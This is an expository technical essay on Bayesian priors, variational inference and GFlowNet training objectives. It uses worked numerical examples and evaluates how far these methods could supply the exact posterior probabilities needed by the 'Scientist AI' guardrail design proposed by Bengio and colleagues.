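Such priorities are easier to defend than a prior that someone has adjusted for its consequences. A cautious designer might multiply the prior odds of harm by ten because missing a real danger would be so serious. For a single yes/no decision by the guardrail, this has the same effect as dividing the threshold odds by ten. But someone who uses the probability for another purpose, such as pricing insurance, could mistake the designer's caution for evidence. Jeffrey's division of labour gives a good reason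 to keep the caution in the threshold, where people can see it.

### Asking people for the prior

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has proposed using human judgement to supply the prior. He starts from the observation that ordinary neural networks already have a kind of prior. Many different networks would fit the same training data, and the details of the optimisation determine which one training finds. This preference for some networks over others can matter a great deal on questions unlike those in the training data, but nobody chose it for its plausibility.

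In Christiano's scheme, which he called "learning the prior", the hypothesis is a text Z. It might contain a few pages of background facts, forecasting models and estimates. A person judges how plausible Z is before looking at the data. Taking Z as given, the person also predicts the outcome y of individual cases from their description x. A network f learns to imitate these predictions, and the system searches for the text that maximises

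log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over all the past cases. This is the logarithm of a prior times a likelihood, so the search finds the text with the highest posterior probability by the person's own lights. The person never has to read the whole dataset, because each prediction concerns only one case.

Suppose a person gives one text a prior of 10% and a stranger text a prior of 0.1%. Suppose also that predictions based on the first text give the actual outcome a probability of 50% in each case, while predictions based on the stranger text give it 60%. After 26 cases the stranger text is the more probable of the two, so the human prior delays this conclusion but doesn't prevent it.

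*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version of the scheme. It describes the goal as producing answers closer to what a human would say after learning from all of the model's data, and calls the approach more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Finding a good text may be much harder than fitting a network directly to the data. Difficult subjects will need more than a few pages, and people would need help from other AI systems to evaluate a text the size of a library. The later *notes on learning the prior* also treats the idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan.

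This approach gives up some of the independence from human judges that made prediction attractive. Its target depends on what a particular person would find plausible, and another person would give different answers. In return, people could read and dispute its written assumptions. The Scientist AI isn't fully independent of human judgement either, because it would measure the length of its theories in natural language, which human judgement has shaped.

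### What a neutral prior rules out

In response to worries about the prior, Bengio and colleagues say it should be broad and epistemically neutral, such as one that favors short descriptions. Hypotheses should then gain or lose weight according to how well they explain the fixed dataset, and never because of what would happen if someone deployed the resulting system. Their safety argument requires this neutrality, and it does not cover cases where someone engineers the prior or the data to produce harmful answers.

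Neutrality in this sense would forbid a manufacturer from lowering the prior for "our product is dangerous" because a high estimate would hurt sales. It still allows different priors. The analysts who start at 50% and 1% could both be neutral, since neither chose a number based on its consequences.

The paper also proves that the posterior is consequence-invariant, but this cannot show that a prior is even-handed. Roughly, the theorem says that the posterior's answers stay the same when future events are relabelled in ways that leave the past and the prior unchanged. The prior determines which relabellings qualify, so the theorem also holds for a lopsided prior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection extends only as far as the prior is even-handed.

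### Which choices the data can correct

Data work well for correcting the weights of hypotheses that have a positive prior and make different predictions, and this can work even when nobody verifies a single claim. If the analyst collects reports on 1,000 similar claims, a prior of 50% implies about 260 cases in which all three sources assert the claim, while a prior of 1% implies about 13. The actual count will soon show which prior is closer, provided the sources really are right 80% of the time. For a claim with no comparable cases and only three reports, whoever sets the prior still decides whether the posterior is 98.5% or 39%.

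Data cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that the designer has left out. The Scientist AI makes such omissions less likely by allowing programs of any length, which Bengio and colleagues expect to cover every known scientific model. But the design also builds in assumptions about the world, including that every future event obeys a causal mechanism that was already at work in the past. This is reasonable, and science could hardly do without it, but data collected up to today cannot test whether it will hold tomorrow. If it fails, people may notice that predictions have become worse and change the class of models, which updating the posterior cannot do.

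Labelling a record as verified has an even stronger effect, because conditioning on a statement gives it a probability of 100%. If someone wrongly stores one source's assertion as a fact, no number of later denials can lower that probability, and the system has to explain the denials in some other way. Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualization may occasionally introduce errors, and they recommend checking data quality and having the system abstain more often when the stakes are high. A designer could also store a measurement as "the instrument displayed 9.8", which leaves open whether the instrument was working.

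Bengio and colleagues describe the choice of which event counts as harm as normative and leave it to people. They add that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, and that theirs does not need to be perfect. Data can show what people usually mean by "harm" and how often an action leads to injury or financial loss, but not whether a guardrail ought to block an action that deceives someone for their own good. Because the definition is not part of the posterior, people could revise it after deployment and query the same predictor with the new definition. Its answers might be less accurate, though, if training had concentrated on the old one.

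## Training with a variational objective when the model is fixed

The posterior can be hard to calculate even when the data, hypotheses and prior are fixed. Variational inference searches for an approximation instead. A computer starts with an approximate posterior q, scores it with a formula that doesn't contain the exact posterior, and adjusts q to raise the score. The usual score is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Everything below assumes that the generative model stays fixed and only q changes, because a system that also learns its model can raise the score without improving its answers.

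### Deriving the ELBO

Write x for the observed data, z for the hidden variable, and p(x, z) for the prior multiplied by the likelihood. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z | x)

for every z that the posterior does not rule out. Taking logarithms, then adding and subtracting ln q(z), gives

ln p(x) = ln [p(x, z) / q(z)] + ln [q(z) / p(z | x)].

The left side is the same whatever z is, so it doesn't change when we average both sides over values of z drawn from q:

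ln p(x) = E_q[ln p(x, z) − ln q(z)] + KL(q ‖ posterior).

The first term on the right is the ELBO. It therefore equals ln p(x) minus the KL divergence from q to the posterior.

The KL divergence can't be negative, because ln t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, with equality only at t = 1. The average of ln [p(z | x) / q(z)] under q is therefore at most the average of p(z | x) / q(z) − 1, which is at most zero, and both are equalities only if q is the posterior. Since ln p(x) does not depend on q, the exact posterior is the only distribution that maximises the ELBO.

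In the example with three assertions, p(x, z) is 0.256 for "true" and 0.004 for "false". The total is 0.26, so the highest possible score is ln 0.26 = −1.347. An answer of 90% scores

0.9 × ln(0.256/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.004/0.1) = −1.453.

The shortfall is 0.106 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). It equals the KL divergence from the answer of 90% to the posterior of 98.5%.

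Calculating the −1.453 required only the prior and the likelihood. With 100 hidden statements, instead of summing over all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, a computer can draw a few thousand from q and average ln p(x, z) − ln q(z).

Bengio and colleagues require the objective to be zero only at the posterior, and ln p(x) − ELBO meets this requirement for the distribution q that it scores. Because ln p(x) is constant, developers can train on this objective without knowing its value. But the requirement covers every query the system might receive, and a single ELBO doesn't. Suppose the system builds q by first answering whether a source lied, then whether the claim is true given that answer. The ELBO penalises errors in those two answers, but not in the system's answer to whether the source lied given that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues concede that in practice the system's answers will never form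 a fully consistent distribution.

### Relative and absolute scores

The ELBO can rank two answers by how close they are to the posterior, even though ln p(x) is unknown, because ln p(x) is the same for both and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. After three assertions, an answer of 50% scores −2.749, which is about 1.3 nats lower than an answer of 90%, so it is further from the posterior by that amount. The term p(1 − p) cancelled in the same way when two forecasters answered the same questions.

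The score ranks answers correctly only when they are for the same data and the same model. If the first two sources assert the claim and the third denies it, p(x) is 0.08, and the exact answer of 80% scores ln 0.08 = −2.526. That is lower than the −1.453 that the mediocre answer of 90% scored after three assertions, so the score alone doesn't show whether an answer is exact.

If the shortfall were known, Pinsker's inequality could be used to limit the error in q's probabilities. When the KL divergence from q to the posterior is G, the probability of any yes/no statement under q differs from its posterior probability by at most √(G/2). For a shortfall of 0.106 nats the limit is 23 percentage points, although the actual error is 8.5. Guaranteeing an error below one percentage point using this bound would require a shortfall below 0.0002 nats. A guardrail that compares the system's answer with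 a threshold needs a margin of this kind, and the ELBO alone isn't enough to calculate one.

A common remedy is to estimate ln p(x) separately. One method draws several values of z from q and averages the ratios p(x, z)/q(z) before taking the logarithm. With the 90% answer and two draws, the expected result is −1.378, and it approaches −1.347 as the number of draws grows, though the answer itself is still 90%. The method can fail badly when q leaves out a hypothesis. If q gives "true" a probability of 100%, every draw produces the same ratio, 0.256, so the estimate stays at −1.363 instead of approaching −1.347, however many draws there are.

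Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, therefore added a second estimator, which starts from the prior and moves gradually towards the posterior. They checked it on simulated images, where they could bound ln p(x) from both above and below. The two bounds were within 0.1 nat of each other on simple images and within 1 nat on harder ones. By Pinsker's inequality, even a gap of 0.1 nat allows an error of up to 22 percentage points in a single probability.

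### The two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence changes if the two distributions swap places. The version in the ELBO, KL(q ‖ posterior), averages over hypotheses weighted by their probability under q, while KL(posterior ‖ q) weights them by their posterior probability. These are usually called the reverse and forward KL, respectively. The table compares them for the claim with three assertions.

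| Answer | ELBO | Reverse KL(q ‖ posterior) | Forward KL(posterior ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.749 | 1.402 | 0.614 |
| 90% | −1.453 | 0.106 | 0.060 |
| 98.5% | −1.347 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | −1.363 | 0.016 | infinite |

Complete certainty gets a higher ELBO than an answer of 90%. Dropping a hypothesis whose posterior probability is ε lowers the ELBO by only −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. This is worrying for a guardrail. Suppose "the claim is false" meant that an action would cause harm, and the guardrail blocked actions with more than a 1% chance of harm. The answer with the higher ELBO would put the chance of harm at zero, so the guardrail would allow an action that it would have blocked at 10%.

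Bengio and colleagues define a failure of "epistemic caution" as an answer very close to 0% or 100% when the posterior is not. They prove that such failures become rare with enough training, assuming the system's answers converge to the posterior. Before convergence, an ELBO would penalise this failure only lightly when the neglected hypothesis is improbable.

If q can take any value, both directions lead to 98.5%. They lead to different answers when q cannot match the posterior. Suppose the evidence shows that exactly one of two employees leaked a document, and each is equally likely to have done it. To save computation, many approximations treat hidden variables as independent, but independent probabilities cannot give each employee 50% and also rule out that both or neither did it. Minimising the reverse divergence then gives one employee 100% and the other 0%, and the score is the same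 whichever employee is given 100%. Minimising the forward divergence gives each of them 50%, but implies a 50% chance that both or neither did it. The minimum divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, in both directions.

The forward answer gives each employee the right probability but misstates the dependence between them. The reverse answer is consistent with the evidence but puts unjustified confidence in one employee's guilt. *Predictive variational inference* (Lai, Linero and Yao, 2026) notes that variational inference typically understates posterior uncertainty, and the reverse answer is an extreme case.

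### Letting a simulator reveal the hidden variable

A generative model can supply the posterior samples needed to minimise the forward divergence, even though nobody can calculate the posterior itself. The computer draws a hidden value z from the prior and then draws data x from the likelihood. Among all the simulated pairs with the same x, the values of z follow the posterior exactly. A network can therefore learn by taking x as input, outputting a distribution q(z | x), and receiving the penalty −ln q(z | x) for the value of z that the simulator drew.

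This is the log score applied to a latent variable. The simulator supplies the variable's true value, just as Nature reveals the outcome in the game Dawid and Musio use to describe scoring. The method goes back to the "sleep" phase of the wake-sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 1995. Scientists who work with simulators now use it under the name neural posterior estimation.

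In 10,000 simulated runs of the three-source example, all three sources assert the claim about 2,600 times. The claim is true in about 2,560 of these runs and false in about 40. Over these runs, a network that answers 90% has an average penalty of 0.139, and one that answers 98.5% has 0.079. The difference of 0.060 is the forward divergence given in the table. A network that answers 100% gets an infinite penalty on the first run where the claim is false.

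Simulation gives developers as many graded cases as they have the compute to generate, even for a question whose true answer can't be observed. But the grades are only as accurate as the simulator. If the simulator assumes that sources are right 80% of the time and real sources are right 60% of the time, a claim that three sources assert is true 77% of the time. A network that answers 98.5% would still get the best possible score in the simulation.

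Lai and colleagues give an example in which more data doesn't help. A model assumes that measurements scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1, when the real standard deviation is 2. As data accumulate, the exact posterior for the mean shrinks to a point, and the model still predicts half the real spread. Instead of targeting the posterior, they choose q so that predictions of the observable data score well under a proper scoring rule. In this example, q settles on a spread of √3 for the mean, which combines with the assumed spread of 1 to give the correct total of 2. The predictions are now right, but q no longer measures how uncertain anyone should be about the mean. Lai and colleagues also point out that the best q need not be unique, since the same extra spread could come from uncertainty about the mean or about the standard deviation.

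The simulated score also barely reflects how the network performs on data that the simulator rarely produces. Suppose 100 sources split evenly over a claim. If each is assumed to be right 80% of the time, the probability of this is less than one in 50 billion, so such a case will almost certainly never appear in training. The exact posterior is 50%, but nothing in training moves the network's answer towards it. Real sources could easily split this way if they are less reliable than assumed. An ELBO calculated on the real reports would at least score the network's answer for those reports.

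Developers can train the network more on the cases they care about. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) analyses training that weights simulated cases by a function of the observed data. The weighting affects only where a limited network is most accurate. It can't correct the simulator or change the best answer in any case with a positive weight.

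### Errors from a limited family and from a shared network

An approximate posterior can fall short for two reasons. The family of distributions may be too limited, as with the two employees, so that even its best member falls short. That shortfall is the approximation gap. The second reason is amortisation, which means training one network to produce q for every input instead of searching for the best q each time. The extra shortfall from sharing the network is the amortisation gap.

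Suppose a network's only input is whether most of the three sources assert the claim. It must give the same answer after three assertions as after two, although the posteriors are 98.5% and 80% respectively. The network can output any probability, so there is no approximation gap. Training on simulated pairs gives a shared answer of 89.6%, which is the correct posterior given only that a majority asserted the claim. Maximising the average ELBO over the same cases gives 94.4%, because the two objectives use opposite directions of the KL divergence.

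Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders. These models generate an image from a set of hidden numbers and use a second network to infer those numbers from the image. After training, they held each model fixed and searched for the best q separately for each of 1,000 images (100 for the hardest dataset). They compared a simple family of q, which treats the hidden numbers as independent, with a more flexible one. The table gives the gaps in nats per image.

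| Images | Approximation gap, simple family | Amortisation gap, simple family | Approximation gap, flexible family | Amortisation gap, flexible family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Small colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the photographs, the flexible family removed most of the approximation gap, but the amortisation gap was still over 40 nats. On the clothing images, a larger inference network reduced the amortisation gap with the simple family from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. With gaps this large, Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing about any particular probability. The errors may be spread thinly over many hidden numbers or concentrated in the one that matters. These are small image models from 2018, so the figures show how the two gaps can compare but don't predict their size in a system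 that reasons about the world.

*Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) explains that the amortisation gap can vanish if a single function gives the best q for every input and the network is expressive enough to learn it. The approximation gap generally remains unless the variational family changes.

How a network summarizes its input can matter as much as its size. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that average the features of n observations into one summary. Like the network given only the majority, they lose information the posterior depends on. Averaging products of the features as well preserves more of it. In the paper's experiments, the gap shrank roughly as n^(−0.81) with the plain average and as n^(−1.75) with the richer summary, so doubling the data cut it by about 43% and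 70% respectively. For networks trained on simulations, *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) proposes a test to tell whether the problem is a bad summary or bad inference from a good one.

Developers can also use more computation on each question. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that has no inference network and instead runs 16 optimisation steps for each new sequence. This avoids amortisation, but stopping the optimisation early leaves an error, which *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) counts separately as an optimisation gap. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) compromises by using a second network to adjust the inference network for each input, and reports smaller amortisation gaps on synthetic data and real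 images.

The Scientist AI would combine fast and slow inference. It could answer directly from its network, or it could average over explanations generated by a component called the Explainer, with the network estimating the probability of each generated statement. Averaging uses more computation per question, but the Explainer is itself an amortised network. If it never generates the explanation that matters, drawing more samples won't reveal the omission.

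### Reasoning traces as hidden variables

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The question and the correct answer are observed, and the reasoning trace is the latent variable. The posterior gives more weight to traces that are likely to lead to the correct answer. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model as q, which receives the correct answer as a hint and writes a trace that leads to that answer.

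In pilot experiments, training q on the ELBO did not work as the researchers had expected. They attribute this partly to the risk that q takes a shortcut, such as copying the answer into the trace. They switched to the forward divergence and kept the reasoning model fixed while they trained q. For each question, the reasoning model wrote several traces without seeing the answer. The researchers estimated how often each trace led to a correct answer and trained q to reproduce the traces in proportion to those success rates. If three traces succeed 80%, 20% and 0% of the time, their weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Jörg Bornschein and Yoshua Bengio derived a similar approximation in 2015.

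The final reasoning model, a four-billion-parameter model trained on the traces from q, averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset. Without the hint, the average was 48.2%. These scores show that the traces were useful for training, but not how close q came to the posterior, because the benchmarks grade only the final answers.

The forward method also requires the reasoning model to sample at least one trace that reaches a correct answer. Otherwise, all the weights are zero and q learns nothing from that question. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) identifies this problem with hard questions, and a second one that applies to either direction of KL divergence. During training, q receives the answer, but a deployed model has only the question. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning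 via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) concludes for the same reason that maximising the ELBO is not enough in this setting. Even if q explains known answers perfectly, the reasoning model may rarely find those explanations by itself.

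## Training with a GFlowNet objective

A developer can use the ELBO to tell which of two approximate posteriors is better, but not whether either is exact, because the ELBO's highest possible value is usually unknown. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is trained with a loss whose lowest possible value is zero, so the developer at least knows what loss perfect training would reach. A group that included Yoshua Bengio introduced GFlowNets in 2021, and researchers have since used them to design molecules, infer causal structure and tune language models.

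### Building a hypothesis step by step

A GFlowNet is a sampler that builds each object through a series of small choices. In the example of the leaked document, it could first choose whether one employee leaked it and then, depending on that choice, whether the other did. If it selects the first employee as the leaker half the time and always gives the opposite answer for the second, it matches the posterior exactly, which independent probabilities for the two employees could not do.

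Several routes may lead to the same object. An explanation made up of "the sources copied one another" and "the first source lied" is the same whichever statement the sampler adds first. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced a training objective that allows for this. For every route, it requires

Z · P_F(τ) = R(h) · P_B(τ | h).

The symbols mean the following:

- h is a finished object, here a hypothesis about the hidden variables.
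- τ is a trajectory, one complete route from an empty start to h.
- P_F(τ) is the probability that the sampler follows this route. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices.
- R(h) is the reward, a positive number that the developer supplies for each hypothesis. The sampler should produce h with probability proportional to R(h).
- P_B(τ | h) is the backward probability, which divides h among the routes that lead to it. It is the product of the probabilities of undoing each step, starting from h, and it adds up to 1 over all the routes to h.
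- Z is a single positive number that training adjusts along with the sampler.

Suppose that Z is 0.5, that the explanation with two statements has a reward of 0.2, and that the backward probabilities are 50% for each of the two orders. The sampler must then follow each order 20% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.5, so it produces the explanation 40% of the time in total. If the backward probabilities were 75% and 25%, the sampler would have to follow the two orders 30% and 10% of the time, again 40% in total. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that any positive backward probabilities are compatible with a correct sampler. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) states that the loss has a unique minimum once a developer fixes these probabilities.

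Summing the condition over all the routes to h eliminates the backward probabilities and leaves Z · P(h) = R(h), where P(h) is the sampler's total probability for h. Summing this over all hypotheses shows that Z equals the total reward, so P(h) is R(h) divided by that total. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the total is the probability of the data, and the division is Bayes' rule. A sampler that satisfies the condition on every trajectory therefore samples from the exact posterior.

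Older GFlowNet losses compare probabilities at a single step or state, so when the sampler finds a good hypothesis, the correction moves back to the first choice one state at a time. Trajectory balance corrects the whole sequence of choices at once, but its training signal can be noisier when the sequence is long.

### A loss with a known minimum

The training loss is the square of the residual,

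ln [Z · P_F(τ) / (R(h) · P_B(τ | h))],

averaged over the trajectories used for training. In the example with three assertions there are two hypotheses, each reached in one step, so P_B is 1. The table uses the correct value of Z, 0.26.

| Hypothesis | Reward | Residual for an answer of 98.5% | Residual for an answer of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.256 | 0 | −0.09 |
| The claim is false | 0.004 | 0 | 1.87 |

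An answer of 90% gives "false" 6.5 times its posterior probability, so the residual is ln 6.5, or 1.87. A developer can tell from this residual that the answer is wrong without knowing the posterior.

But the developer can detect the error only by comparing at least two hypotheses, because Z is also learned. If Z were 0.284, the residual for "true" would be zero and the residual for "false" would be 1.96.

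If the sampler trains on its own draws, the value of ln Z that minimises the loss for an answer of 90% is that answer's ELBO, −1.453. The remaining loss, 0.346, is the variance of ln R(h) − ln q(h), where q(h) is the sampler's probability for h. The variance is zero when the ratio of reward to probability is the same for every hypothesis the sampler produces.

*GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) shows that the two methods also adjust the sampler in the same direction. This holds when the backward probabilities are fixed and the sampler trains on its own draws. Write ∇ for the rate of change as the sampler's parameters change. For hypotheses reached in one step, holding the draws fixed, the gradient of half the squared residual is the average of

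[ln Z + ln q(h) − ln R(h)] · ∇ln q(h).

The gradient of KL(q ‖ posterior) is the same average without ln Z. Dropping ln Z doesn't change the average, because ∇ln q(h) averages to zero when the probabilities q(h) add up to 1. With limited samples, the methods differ only in how they reduce noise in the gradient estimate.

Under these conditions, a GFlowNet can drop an improbable hypothesis with little penalty, as with the ELBO. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) reports that earlier researchers trained GFlowNets directly on divergences used in variational inference and found no improvement over the usual losses. A practical advantage of trajectory balance is that developers can train on trajectories the current sampler did not generate (off-policy training), because the balance condition must hold for every trajectory.

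### The hypothesis that the sampler never visits

A loss of zero is convincing only if training has checked the hypotheses that matter. Suppose the sampler produces only two of three hypotheses. The learned value of Z is 0.5.

| Hypothesis | Reward | Sampler's probability | Z × sampler's probability | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 60% | 0.3 | 30% |
| B | 0.2 | 40% | 0.2 | 20% |
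| C | 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 50% |

For A and B, the third numeric column matches the reward, so both residuals are zero. If the sampler trains only on its own draws, its loss is zero even though it has missed half the posterior. The learned Z is half the correct value of 1. A developer could detect this error by adding up the rewards, but with many hidden variables the sum has too many terms to calculate.

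A neural network would usually give C a small positive probability. If that probability is one in a million, the squared residual for C is about 191, but C is drawn so rarely that it adds only 0.0002 to the average loss. A few thousand training draws would probably not include C at all.

The usual remedy is exploration, such as ε-greedy, in which the sampler takes a random step with a small probability ε and otherwise samples from its learned policy. If one draw in ten were uniformly random over the three hypotheses, C would turn up about once in 30 draws, and training on its large residual would soon correct the sampler. Finding the right hypothesis this way is much harder with 100 hidden yes/no statements. A billion uniformly random draws would have less than a one in 10²¹ chance of including a particular combination.

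The formal guarantee requires full support, meaning that every complete trajectory has a positive probability of appearing in training. *Order-Preserving GFlowNets* (2023) states that, for trajectory balance, the sampler draws from the target distribution if the training policy has full support and the balance condition holds. A probability of one in 10²¹ satisfies full support, but a trajectory that rare is very unlikely to appear in training if the developer can make only a billion draws.

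Exploration can also waste training on regions that the sampler already fits well. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives the example of a ring-shaped target distribution, where ε-greedy training may draw too often from a well-fitted region and misrepresent other regions of high probability. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) derives a more general result, that the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to a measure of how far the training draws are from the target distribution. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) found GFlowNets sensitive to off-policy training, so training on other trajectories isn't automatically safe either.

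The problem is easier if somebody can name hypothesis C, because a developer can then start from C, use the backward probabilities to find a route to it, and train on that route. But for a guardrail, the dangerous explanation may be one that nobody has thought of.

### From a small loss to a small error

Training a large network rarely ends with a loss of exactly zero, so developers need to know what a small loss implies. Hu and colleagues prove that

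KL(sampler ‖ target) + KL(target ‖ sampler) ≤ c · √(2KL̄).

Here L̄ is half the average squared residual over the training draws. The number c measures the total difference between the sampler's and the target's distributions over routes, and is at most 2. K measures coverage, and is large if training rarely draws the routes on which the two distributions differ.

For the answer of 90%, trained on its own draws with Z = 0.26, L̄ is 0.179, c is 0.169 and K is 5. The bound is 0.226, and the true sum of the two divergences is 0.166. This bound is useful, but calculating c and K required the exact posterior. Using the general limit c ≤ 2 instead raises the bound to 2.7, which is too weak to be useful. In the example with hypotheses A, B and C, training never draws C, so K is infinite and the bound gives no information.

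A limit on every residual would give a stronger guarantee. If every residual were between -0.05 and 0.05, the sampler's probability for any statement about the hidden variables would be within about 10.5% of its posterior probability. For a posterior risk of 5%, the sampler would give an answer between 4.5% and 5.5%, which is the kind of margin a guardrail needs. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Lei and colleagues that derives guarantees from a uniform limit of this kind. However, it is difficult to establish the limit for trajectories that nobody has examined. Tristan Deleu's doctoral thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), describes bounds based on the largest error over all trajectories as "often impractical" for measuring how close a sampler is to its target.

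More training may not remove the error, because a network may be unable to represent the correct sampler. Hu and colleagues show that part of the imbalance can have no effect on the gradient, so training can stall while the sampler is still wrong. This part is zero if a table stores a separate number for each choice, but such a table would be far too large for most problems. Under several conditions, including good coverage, the sum of the two divergences shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T training steps, down to a floor set by what the network cannot represent. Quadrupling the steps would then halve the part above the floor. Hu and colleagues say these conditions still need checking in practice, particularly for neural networks.

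*When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) proves that GFlowNets using a common type of graph neural network cannot learn some target distributions. Such a network can give different graphs the same internal description, and then it can't assign them different probabilities. Giving the network information about the states each choice leads to removes some of these failures.

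Da Silva and colleagues also show that the effect of an imbalance depends on where it occurs. They describe the sampler's probabilities as a flow that divides at each choice. In one example, a tree of ten yes/no choices leads to 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, and the total flow is 100 units. If the sampler sends ten extra units down one of the first two branches, their formula puts its total variation from the target between 4.5 and 9.1 percentage points. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.) The lower figure applies if the extra flow spreads evenly over the hypotheses below that branch, and the higher one if it all ends at a single hypothesis. Early choices dominated a related loss on two of their four test problems. Giving those choices less weight made training converge faster on these two and about equally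 fast on the others.

### Experiments on graphs and reasoning

A GFlowNet can be tested directly on small problems, because a computer can list every hypothesis and calculate the exact posterior. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) did this for causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. The data are values of the variables, and the graph is latent. There are 29,281 possible graphs without loops for five variables but about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten, which is too many to list for an exact comparison.

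Deleu and colleagues' GFlowNet builds each graph from scratch, one edge at a time. The standard alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves from one graph to a similar one and can spend a long time among similar graphs. Deleu and colleagues report that the GFlowNet closely approximated the exact posterior on small graphs, and that it compared favourably with Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational methods on simulated and real data. These results show that the objective can work when a formula supplies the reward and the network is adequate. On larger graphs, a good result is weaker evidence that the sampler has found every important hypothesis, because there are too many hypotheses to list.

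In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2024), Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and colleagues applied a GFlowNet objective to language models. The hidden object was a piece of text, such as the reasoning between a question and its answer, and the reward came from the probabilities of a pretrained language model. Suppose the pretrained model writes one line of reasoning with probability 10% and gives the correct answer after it 20% of the time. It writes a second line with probability 1% but gives the correct answer after it 90% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities for each line gives rewards of 0.02 and 0.009. If these were the only two lines, a correct sampler would choose the first about 69% of the time and the second about 31%, while ordinary reward maximisation would always choose the first.

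The training target in this work is the posterior under the pretrained model. If that model assigns high probability to a false explanation because people often write it, even a perfect sampler will reproduce the mistake.

### Measuring whether the sampler is correct

Many GFlowNet researchers judge a sampler by how many high-reward objects it finds or by their average reward. Da Silva and colleagues argue that these measures can mislead. One common measure of "accuracy" divides the average reward of the sampler's draws by the average reward under the target distribution, and caps the result at 100%. In the example with hypotheses A, B and C, the target's average reward is 0.38. A sampler that always returns C has an average of 0.5, so its score is capped at 100%. The sampler that misses C has an average of 0.26 and scores 68%. Yet both samplers are equally far from the posterior, at 50 percentage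 points in total variation.

Da Silva and colleagues instead propose comparing the sampler with the target inside random subsets of hypotheses. For the sampler that misses C, the comparison works as follows:

| Subset | Sampler's probabilities within the subset | Target's probabilities within the subset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 0 points |
| A and C | 100%, 0% | 37.5%, 62.5% | 62.5 points |
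| B and C | 100%, 0% | 28.6%, 71.4% | 71.4 points |

The average difference is about 45 points, close to the total variation of 50. The method needs only the rewards inside each subset, so a developer doesn't have to know the total reward. In experiments, the measure correlated strongly with the true error and needed up to a thousand times less computation.

This is a better test than average reward, and developers can run it when exact enumeration is impossible. But a subset can reveal a missing hypothesis only if it contains that hypothesis. With three hypotheses, two of the three pairs contain C. With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, the result depends on how the developer chooses the subsets, and subsets drawn from the sampler itself would tend to leave out the hypotheses it has missed.

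### The loss that the Scientist AI would need

Like trajectory balance, the loss that the Scientist AI design requires is zero only at the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call this loss J. Their 2026 paper gives conditions that J must meet, but not a complete formula or a training algorithm.

On paper, the requirement is easy to satisfy. For example, one could choose

J(Q) = Σ w(x, y) · [Q(y | x) − Pₙ(y | x)]²,

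where the sum runs over all queries and the weights w are positive and add up to 1. This J is zero only at the posterior. The trouble is that calculating it requires the posterior probabilities that the system is supposed to learn.

A network could still minimise this J if it had samples from the posterior. For each query, a computer would draw a hypothesis from the posterior given the context x, record 1 if y is true under it and 0 otherwise, and penalise the squared difference from the network's answer. *The GFlowNets and Amortized Marginalization Tutorial* describes this way of training a network to output an average that is too expensive to calculate. The expected penalty for a query is

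[Q(y | x) − Pₙ(y | x)]² + Pₙ(y | x) · [1 − Pₙ(y | x)],

which is the expected Brier score with the posterior in place of the forecaster's real probability. Its minimum is no longer zero. For a posterior of 80%, even a perfect answer has a penalty of 0.16.

A GFlowNet could supply the posterior samples, but any hypothesis it missed would also be missing from the network's training. Suppose an action causes harm only if hypothesis C is true, and the posterior probability of harm is 50%. If the GFlowNet misses C, a network trained on its samples would learn to answer 0%, and its penalty would be zero.

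The GFlowNet would also need a reward for explanations written in natural language. In structure learning, standard statistical models give a formula for the probability of the data under each graph. No comparable formula gives the probability that an envious colleague will make a false accusation. The Scientist AI's hypotheses are programs that specify such mechanisms, so in principle each program determines the probability of the data. But calculating the reward exactly would require going through the whole dataset for every program the sampler proposed.

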